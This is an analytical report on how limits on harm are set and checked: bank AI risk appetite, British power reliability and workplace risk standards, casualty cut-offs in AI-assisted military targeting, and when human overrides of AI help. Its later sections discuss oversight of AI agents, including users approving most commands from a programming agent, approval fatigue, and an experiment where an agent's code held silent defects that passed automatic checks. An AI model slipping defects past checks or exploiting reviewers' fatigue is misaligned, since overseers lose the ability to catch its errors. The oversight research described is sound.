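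American regulators have taken a different approach to risk appetite. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI that does not require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk (OCC, 2026). Instead, banks should count AI's contribution within existing categories such as credit and operational risk. This has some merit, because a fraud loss does a bank the same harm whether a model or a clerk let it through. The drawback is that no one has to add up the risk that AI creates across the bank, so a single faulty model used in six departments could appear as six small risks.

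The framework also partly fills a gap left in spring 2026, when US regulators overhauled their guidance on model risk and, as the law firm Orrick (2026) notes, explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argued that the old guidance did not suit language models but that removing it without a replacement was risky. The new framework gives examiners illustrative considerations, which fall well short of a rule.

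### How many hours without power

The electricity industry publishes one of its main limits. Great Britain's reliability standard is a loss-of-load expectation of three hours a year. Planners simulate many possible years with different weather and power station breakdowns, and the hours in which supply would fall short of demand should average no more than three a year. In a shortfall, the grid operator would try emergency measures first and, if those fell short, disconnect only some customers, so the standard doesn't mean that every home loses power for three hours.

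The figure comes from a comparison of two costs. Adding one megawatt of capacity costs a certain amount each year. In every hour of shortage, that megawatt supplies one megawatt-hour that customers would otherwise have gone without. It is worth adding capacity until the yearly cost of another megawatt equals the value of the electricity it saves:

cost of new capacity = value of lost load × hours of shortage

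The value of lost load is the price put on a megawatt-hour that customers want and don't get. When the government set the standard in 2013, it used a cost of about £47,000 a year for each megawatt of new capacity and a value of about £17,000 for each megawatt-hour of lost load. Dividing £47,000 by £17,000 gives 2.8 hours a year, which the government rounded to three.

The £17,000 came largely from a survey in which London Economics, a consultancy, asked households and small businesses to choose between hypothetical power cuts with different amounts of compensation. At £17,000 per megawatt-hour, an hour's power cut is valued at £17 for a home that would have used one kilowatt. The households' answers came to roughly £11,000 per megawatt-hour and the small businesses' to roughly £40,000. The formula would give a standard of 4.3 hours using the household figure alone, and 1.2 hours using the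 business figure. If a new power station cost twice as much and customers valued electricity as before, the best standard would be 5.5 hours.

Most grid planners in North America use an older rule that supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years. Engineers adopted it as a convention in the mid-twentieth century and did not derive it from what customers would pay. If a typical shortage lasts three hours, the rule allows 0.3 hours a year, a tenth of the British figure. At the British cost of capacity, that implies a value of lost load of about £157,000 per megawatt-hour. The comparison is rough, since planners differ on whether they count a shortage before or after emergency measures. Some have read the rule as 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year, which is eight times as long and close to the British standard.

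Neither standard accounts for how deep a shortage is. An hour when supply falls 1% short counts the same as an hour when it falls 30% short. Depth mattered in Texas in February 2021, when a winter storm left more than four million homes and businesses without power, many of them for days. In 2024 the state's utility commission adopted a standard that limits the length and size of shortages as well as their frequency.

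In Britain, the three-hour reliability standard determines how much capacity the government aims to buy. The National Energy System Operator, which runs the grid, estimates the need and ministers set a target. An auction then pays power stations, batteries and other suppliers to be available. Control room engineers follow different rules. They have to keep the frequency within 1% of 50 hertz and run the network so that it can withstand the sudden loss of a major line or power station. An AI adviser's switching recommendations have to stay within these limits. If the AI wrongly takes a line out of service and blacks out a town, the outage doesn't count towards the three hours, because the standard covers only shortages of supply. Planners can therefore meet the best-known limit in the system even if the AI performs badly.

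### How much risk of death is tolerable

Some failures at power stations and industrial plants kill people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, sorts such risks into three bands according to a person's chance of being killed in a year:

| Band | Yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
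| Tolerable | Between those limits and about 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Keep the risk there, usually with ordinary precautions |

In the middle band, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, and a fault in its control software gives each of them a 1 in 50,000 risk of death each year. That is an average of 0.02 deaths a year. British officials value preventing a death at very roughly £2 million, so removing the risk is worth about £40,000 a year. A safeguard that costs £50,000 a year would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would probably still have to install it, because £50,000 is not grossly more than £40,000.

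The HSE's approach makes the operator keep reducing risk after it has met the limit. Under a simple cap, an optimiser will usually take as much risk as the cap allows. An engineer could give software an instruction similar to the HSE's by combining a cap with a penalty weight well above £2 million per expected death.

### Who has a say, who pays and who can see the number

| | Bank's fraud limit | British reliability standard | HSE's risk bands |
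|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | The board, then managers and engineers | Ministers | The regulator |
| Who had a say | Mostly the bank's own staff and supervisors | Industry, the public and surveyed customers | Industry and the public |
| Who bears the loss | The bank for most missed fraud, customers for blocked payments | Customers who lose supply | Workers and neighbours |
| Who can see the number | The bank and its supervisors | Anyone | Anyone, though not always the estimate for a particular site |

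The HSE first published its risk bands in 1988, for nuclear power stations, because the inspector who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor had recommended that it explain what risks it considered tolerable. This gave people who disagreed a document they could challenge. Electricity customers also had some influence on the reliability standard, though only through a survey that averaged their answers.

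Bank customers have less say, because no bank asks the public how many legitimate payments its fraud model should hold. The FSB did consult on general guidance, but the more than 120 respondents listed in FSB (2026) were mostly financial firms, technology companies, consultants and trade bodies. Finance Watch and Better Markets, which campaign for the public interest in finance, were among the few exceptions.

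Banks have a good reason to keep the threshold secret, because a fraudster who knew it could design payments to stay below it. But a bank could publish how many honest payments it held last year, and for how long, without helping fraudsters much. Britain's payments regulator has already set a precedent by publishing fraud and refund rates for individual banks.

### Limits that nobody can check from the inside

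A sceptic might say much of this is for show, because directors approve a risk appetite statement and an engineer enters a threshold, but none of them understands the model. The FSB's draft concedes that even a system's developers may not know how it turns a particular input into an output. GFMA acknowledges that banks often can't see how their suppliers trained or tested the models they supply.

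The objection is weakest where errors are frequent and come to light quickly, because a bank or its supervisor can then check a limit without looking inside the model. Under the Basel standard for trading, a desk compares each day's result with the value at risk its model forecast. With a 99% value at risk, losses should exceed the forecast on about two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. If they exceed it on more than 12, the desk must calculate its capital with the regulators' standard formula instead of its own model.

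A fraud model makes enough decisions for a similar test, though the results are less complete. If the bank holds a payment and the customer gives up, the bank may never learn whether the payment was honest. It can learn more by releasing a small random sample of the payments it would have held and recording what happens, but it will then pay for some frauds it could have stopped.

The sceptic has a point about rare failures. A power system that exactly meets the one-in-ten-years rule has a 37% chance of going ten years without a shortage. A system with twice the permitted risk still has a 14% chance, so ten good years prove little about either. Electricity planners have long faced this problem. They can't confirm the level of risk by waiting, but they can examine the inputs to their estimates, such as how often each type of power station breaks down and how demand rises in cold weather. In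 Britain, an independent panel of experts reviews the system operator's analysis every year.

A bank that buys a language model has no list of the model's parts with a failure rate for each. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes a serious error less than once in a million actions, the bank would need about three million trials with no serious errors, under conditions like those in actual use. The supplier may then update the model, which could make those results obsolete.

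A limit on the model's error rate therefore guarantees almost nothing about rare and severe harm, even if a board has approved it. Bounded deployment, which limits what the agent can reach, is much better. If ordinary code outside the model blocks any transfer above £250 without a person's approval, and caps the daily total, a director can ask to watch someone try to get past it. The agent can still make bad decisions below £250, and the person may approve a bad one above it. But the director would know roughly how much money the agent could lose in a day, which an approved error rate doesn't show.

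## Who sets the limit on civilian deaths in targeting

The law of war requires commanders to make a judgement about civilian deaths before each attack. It gives them no numerical limit, unlike the loss limits that a bank's directors can set in pounds and electricity planners can set in hours. Armed forces have tried more than once to turn the judgement into figures their staff can apply quickly.

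### A rule without a number

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The wording comes from Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the principle. The related rule of distinction forbids attackers from aiming at civilians or civilian buildings at all, and the rule of precaution requires them to do what they feasibly can to check the target and spare bystanders.

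The civilian harm a commander may accept depends on what the attack would achieve, so a single number wouldn't fit the rule. Ten expected deaths might be lawful if the target is a missile launcher about to fire on a city, and plainly unlawful if it is one sentry. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note on AI and the law of targeting, explains that the test is what a reasonable commander would decide in good faith with the information available at the time. The test is difficult to apply, and Dorsey thinks it should be, given what is at stake.

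An attack can therefore be lawful even if the commander is nearly certain that civilians will die. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Defense Daily that a stricter rule would encourage fighters to surround themselves with civilians. An attack can also kill far more people than expected without breaking the rule. In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in Mosul, Iraq, and more than 100 civilians died. The Pentagon said that the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State and that the strike was lawful. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the military's investigator concluded that he would have refused if he had known. How well the rule protects civilians therefore depends heavily on the estimate the commander receives.

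### How staff estimate the deaths

The US military calls its procedure collateral damage estimation. The current instruction is classified, but an older version is public, and in outline the staff work through five steps:

1. They confirm that the target is a military one and check it against a list of hospitals, schools and other protected sites.
2. They mark the area around the aiming point in which the weapon could hurt people, and look for civilian buildings inside it.
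3. If they find any, they try to shrink the area with a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse or a different angle of attack.
4. If civilian buildings are still inside the area, they estimate how many people will be in them at that time of day and how many the weapon would kill or injure.
5. They give the result to a commander, who approves the strike, refuses it or refers it upwards.

The fourth step is a multiplication. In simplified form,

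expected deaths = floor area affected × people per square metre × share of them killed

Suppose a bomb would affect 400 square metres of a block of flats. If planners assume one person for every 40 square metres at night and that half of those people would die, they estimate five deaths. If half the residents are out during the day, the estimate for a daytime strike falls to 2.5.

The weak point in an estimate of civilian deaths is usually the number of people assumed to be in the area. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used old census figures. He also said the military had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015, so nobody compared the predicted deaths with the real ones. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it was generally impractical to isolate how well one estimation tool worked. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote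 a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said such statistics were needed because predictions and outcomes differed. Banks' trading desks, by contrast, have to check their forecasts against results every day.

The estimate of civilian deaths counts only bystanders. If analysts mistake a civilian for a fighter, or a school for a barracks, the estimate leaves out the people they have misidentified. Better population data would not fix this error, because it happens in the first step, when analysts identify the target.

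### A figure that sends the decision upwards

The non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which the officer in charge of a strike must get a more senior commander's approval. That commander can approve a strike above the cut-off, so the value doesn't cap civilian deaths.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran drone operations early in the Afghan war, traces the idea of a cut-off for civilian deaths to 7 October 2001. An armed drone had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around him might be civilians, and Omar drove away. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, then held a conference to settle numbers in advance. Gersten says the commanders wanted a figure that would stop lawyers from second-guessing them. This is one participant's memory,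 but it suggests that the cut-off began at least partly as a way to get strikes approved.

Press reports in the summer of 2003 said that strikes in Iraq expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. According to the reports, commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and he had approved all of them.

In the campaign against Islamic State, the limit for most targets was zero civilian deaths during much of Barack Obama's presidency, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. The limit varied with the target. Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign, said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. He sometimes woke Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15. Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100".

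Requests that are always approved look like a formality, though having to wake a four-star general may have discouraged some officers from asking. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, sees strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to fewer civilian deaths. Their effect is hard to isolate, because commanders also tend to get more latitude when the fighting moves into crowded cities. Deptula thinks the zero limit backfired by prolonging the war and giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

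The Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. Its spokesman said "we did not find them to be either effective or useful".

### The plan that followed, and its end

In 2022 Austin, by then defence secretary, issued a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which relied on specialist staff and better information instead of a cut-off for civilian deaths. Planners were to map in real time where civilians were and study the risks to them before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). That addressed the worst weakness of the old estimates. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Deptula doubted that methods designed for fighting insurgents would keep up in a war with China.

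The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. More than a dozen current and former officials told Allam that the administration had also let lower-ranking commanders authorise lethal force and had widened the categories of target. The government also wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Congress would have to change the law first. Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. An assistant may help one person read more reports, but it will not help anyone compare predictions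 with outcomes if the records are gone.

### What sources said about Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. The officers said the army approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90% of the time. The length of the list depended on the score at which someone counted as a militant, which changed over time.

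The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. One told Abraham, in a remark quoted by Dorsey, that a strike with 20 civilian deaths could go ahead "even without special permission". In the American system, that would be a cut-off of 20 for the lowest-ranking targets.

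A limit on bystander deaths doesn't protect people wrongly identified as militants. If the 10% error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants, and an estimate of collateral damage would have counted none of them as civilians. Even with a limit of zero bystanders, one strike in ten would have targeted the wrong person.

The Israeli military denied most of this. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said it doesn't carry out strikes when it expects excessive civilian harm.

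Outsiders can't settle the matter, because they have no access to Lavender or the records of individual strikes. The officers were anonymous, and each may have seen only part of the process. The 37,000 figure counts names on a list, not deaths, and nobody has published a count of people killed because the software was wrong. The evidence on the limit itself is better. In December 2024, Patrick Kingsley and colleagues reported in the New York Times that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day, but said it had followed the law.

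Kingsley and colleagues also described a rarer kind of limit, a daily total across all strikes. A second order, issued a day later, allowed strikes to endanger no more than 500 civilians a day. Commanders removed the limit two days after that.

### A longer list under the same limit

A limit on each strike leaves the total free to grow, as it does for a payment system that makes more decisions. Take an invented headquarters with a limit of five expected civilian deaths per strike, which buys software that finds ten times as many targets:

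| | Before the software | With it | With it, and half the harm per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes per day | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Limit per strike | 5 deaths | 5 deaths | 5 deaths |
| Deaths the limit permits per day | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average expected deaths per strike | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total expected deaths per day | 20 | 200 | 100 |

In the last column, the software halves the expected civilian deaths per strike, but five times as many civilians die each day. To keep the daily total at 20, it would have to cut expected deaths per strike by 90%.

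The example assumes that the headquarters wouldn't have struck the extra targets without the software. If it would have struck the same 2,000 sites anyway, the software only shortens the campaign, which could save lives. But software that searches more data will also find targets that analysts wouldn't have looked for, many of them less valuable. Proportionality requires a commander to accept less civilian harm for those targets, whereas a fixed limit allows the same harm for every target.

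The tenfold increase is realistic. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times what its staff could process before they had the Maven Smart System. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many people worked in parallel and some targets had probably been on file for years.

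The law doesn't limit total civilian deaths, since commanders apply proportionality to each attack. The Pentagon counts deaths afterwards, and it acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a figure that excludes its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026).

There is also no good evidence that the software has made individual strikes safer. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow, though those results are weak evidence about the current version. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's targeting had reduced harm or improved accuracy. Maven may not have caused the rise in deaths, because the number of strikes and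 the rules for approving them can change at the same time. But a military will struggle to show that its software helps if it rarely compares predicted civilian deaths with actual ones.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children. A separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 had died. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days later the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. By 23 October the Pentagon still had not published its inquiry or said when it would, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

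The accounts agree that the target information was out of date. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times.

Reporters have found at least two points when someone could have caught the mistake. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noted changes at the site years before the strike, but investigators found that others missed the note and that the military's systems did not share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN the platform for developing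 targets carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

The role of AI is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people working with old information. In October, Bloomberg's sources added that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and civilian harm specialists never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

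These accounts can all be true. People failed to correct a record, the software turned the record into a recommendation, and other people accepted it. It is unknown whether Maven changed the outcome. Without Maven, staff using the same record might have chosen the same building, or they might have taken long enough over a shorter list to notice the playground. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that doesn't show how much the human checked.

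A lower casualty limit would probably not have saved the school. Because the building was recorded as a military facility, an estimate could have put the expected civilian deaths inside it at or near zero. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object, which concerns distinction, not proportionality. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

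Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the AI compares old records with recent satellite images, but not if it relies on the same records that were wrong in February.

### What Congress heard about speed

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves less time to intervene. They were concerned about software that only makes recommendations as well as autonomous weapons. The witness list in the commission's *Artificial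 Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) consists of researchers and advocates, including people from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. It includes no serving military official who could have described how long a review takes in practice.

Senators had already introduced several bills on military AI in May and June. Just Security observes that most rely on human judgement as the main safeguard, but that none specifies how much time or information a person needs to exercise it. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill comes closest to a loss limit. It would require evidence that AI systems used in applying force make errors no more often than trained human operators do. That would be better than having no standard, but because the limit applies per decision, it would not cap the total number of errors.

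### Whether to write the number down

Dorsey opposes expressing proportionality in figures, and argues that AI will worsen a habit that began with cut-off values. A number produced early can anchor the commander's thinking. If the screen shows four expected deaths and a limit of five, the commander may simply check that four is less than five instead of judging whether this target is worth four lives, which is the legal question. Dorsey also expects commanders who keep accepting such figures to lose practice in judging for themselves and to start seeing civilians as data points. The note draws on legal analysis, research on bias and conversations with military lawyers, and does not test whether commanders behave differently when they are shown a number.

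Some commanders dislike the numbers for a different reason. Gersten sees proportionality as a decision officers train for throughout their careers, and thinks a number fixed beforehand can't account for the confusion and speed of battle.

Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, by contrast, told Defense Daily that a cut-off, or something like it, forces a discussion of which civilian deaths are acceptable. Woods made a similar point about air forces, whose crews and commanders rarely meet the people below. A written figure also gives lawyers and legislators something to challenge. Garlasco cared less about the cut-off because he saw little use in a limit on an estimate that nobody had checked. He wanted better data, such as mobile phone records showing when people were in an area. He accepted that accurate figures might sometimes justify more force, where the old estimates had been too high.

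If a strike under the limit goes ahead with no further legal assessment, Dorsey's objection is hard to answer, and the accounts from Gaza suggest how much harm that can do. An armed force could instead use the limit only to stop a strike or refer it to a higher commander, never to approve one. It would also need a running total of civilian deaths that triggers a review of the whole campaign, and someone to count the dead afterwards and correct the estimates.

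American doctrine has set no cut-off for civilian deaths since 2018, although the classified rules for the Iran war may have included one. The 2022 plan was meant to replace the cut-off with the judgement of trained people, but the government had dismantled most of the plan before the first missile hit Minab.

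## When a person can override in time and improve the outcome

If a human made the final decision to strike the school in Minab, as David Petraeus believes, that person could have prevented the attack but did not. An override helps only if it comes before the harm and the people using it stop enough errors to make up for the good decisions they spoil.

### Faster than the harm

Before an override takes effect, a person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do and do it. The time condition is

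detection + understanding + decision + action < time until the harm

Suppose a faulty update makes a bank's fraud model release stolen money at £4,000 a minute. If the board will accept a loss of £100,000 from any one fault, staff have 25 minutes from when the losses start to override the model.

| Step | Without preparation | With an alarm and override authority |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
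| Understanding | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Decision | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Action | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Total | 49 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Loss | £196,000 | £88,000 |

The alarm alerts staff when the model is releasing an unusual number of payments, and the duty manager can override the model without having to find a director. The slowest step is then working out what has gone wrong. Staff could avoid most of that delay by switching to fixed rules first and looking for the cause afterwards, which makes sense if running on fixed rules for an hour costs little.

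In real failures, people have been delayed at different steps. Before the 2003 blackout in North America, control room staff in Ohio missed the trouble because their alarm software had failed. In 2012, staff at the trading firm Knight Capital could not find a fault quickly enough, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Thapa and colleagues list the time from detection to containment as one of five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure. Operators should also count the time before detection, which can be the longest part.

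Slow harm can be as hard to stop as fast harm if nobody notices it. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), an advisory group of banks and technology firms warned that trouble could spread within minutes if an AI supplier failed. It also described related errors that build up gradually across many firms and may become visible only when someone compares them. There would be plenty of time to correct such errors, but staff at any one bank might not know they existed.

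When harm can occur within milliseconds, as it can on a power grid, an independent device must override the AI. People decide earlier, when they choose the device's settings.

### Right often enough

People who are free to overrule a system will stop some of its errors and also some of its correct actions. Let q be the share of the system's actions that are wrong, h the share of those errors that people catch and correct, and f the share of its correct actions that they wrongly overrule. Without people, the error rate is q. With them, it is

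q × (1 − h) + (1 − q) × f

The first term covers the errors that people miss, and the second covers the good actions they spoil. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, human discretion helps when this total is smaller than q. That condition simplifies to q × h > (1 − q) × f, and then to

q > f / (h + f)

Suppose people catch 80% of errors and wrongly overrule 5% of correct actions. The break-even error rate is 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. For 10,000 decisions, the results on either side of it look like this:

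| | System wrong 10% of the time | System wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without people | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors people catch | 800 | 80 |
| Correct actions they overrule | 450 | 495 |
| Errors with people | 650 | 515 |

The same people, with the same skill, improve the weaker system but make the better one five times worse. Because the better system is right 99% of the time, they have far more correct actions to overrule than mistakes to fix, and they introduce more errors than they correct.

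The answer can reverse when a missed error causes a larger loss than a wrong override. Suppose the loss is ten times as large. At an error rate of 1%, catching 80 errors prevents 800 units of loss and the 495 wrong overrides cause 495, so human overrides now produce a net gain of 305 units. The break-even error rate falls to about 0.6%. At 1%, human discretion reduces total losses as long as a missed error causes more than about 6.2 times the loss of a wrong override.

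An operator can therefore ask how much harm a wrong override would do. Delaying an honest payment for ten minutes usually does little, but cutting off a town because an engineer misread a display, or switching off a missile defence during an attack, does serious harm. The formula also leaves out the reviewers' wages and the delay they add to every decision.

People are most useful when they have information the system lacks. An engineer who studies the same sensor readings as the AI will tend to repeat its mistakes, but one who phones the substation may learn that a sensor is broken. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models both this overlap in information and "correlation neglect", in which people treat the AI's advice as new evidence even though it rests on facts they have already considered.

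### The ironies of automation

The calculation treats h as fixed, but h tends to fall as the system gets better. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained much of the reason in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job because they think people do it badly, then ask people to check the machine's work. The machine takes over the routine work and leaves the operator with the emergencies, which are the hardest part. The operator also gets less practice, so their skill fades. Bainbridge pointed to older research in which people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened.

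Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms. An engineer commits an error of omission by missing a fault because no alarm sounded, and an error of commission by carrying out a bad switching action because the software recommended it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when mentally overloaded.

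Some people make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and reject advice they should take. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a review in which people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a system can therefore raise the break-even point. If a supplier cuts a system's error rate from 10% to 1%, and the people supervising it relax and catch 40% of errors instead of 80%, the break-even point rises from 5.9% to 11%. The system's error rate was above the break-even point before the change and is below it afterwards.

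### What people catch in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

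The average combines gains and losses, in a pattern that fits the break-even rule. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one experiment, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another with the same design, where the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. A person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems they studied, so this is mostly evidence about people who are free to override the AI.

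The same pattern holds for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though that finding is exploratory. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the two analyses reach the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

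A bank shouldn't read these averages as a reason to remove its fraud analysts. A plain accuracy score counts every error equally, so a combination of analyst and AI that scores lower may still be worth having if it prevents the most expensive mistakes.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch a programming agent's errors. The 36 participants supervised an agent whose code sometimes contained a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned them that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded as on those where they failed. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but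 experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

People who approve actions all day may catch far fewer dangerous ones. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before running commands. Users approved 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users missed dangerous ones. The software site Hyrax describes a more informative test, in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed level.

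If users refuse 3% of all requests, they can't wrongly refuse much more than 3% of the safe ones. With an h of 13.6% and an f of 3%, the break-even error rate is about 18%, assuming that testers and ordinary users behave alike. The true break-even rate is lower because dangerous commands do more harm than needless refusals, but user approval is still a poor safeguard. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work with fewer interruptions, but the decline over a session is what its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue.

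Experts also defer at the wrong moments. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where the sources seemed not to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they seemed to support it. The doctors themselves judged whether the sources supported the AI, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, an AI adviser that cites a plausible page of the operating manual could be harder to overrule than one that gives no reason.

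*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice in a military decision. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Among people advised by AI, those with the least background in the subject changed their answer about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge encourages overreliance. But changing an answer was often correct, so these rates mainly measure how willing people were to defer.

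In a follow-up study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Training may explain the gap, but the cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways, and no participant was facing a real missile attack.

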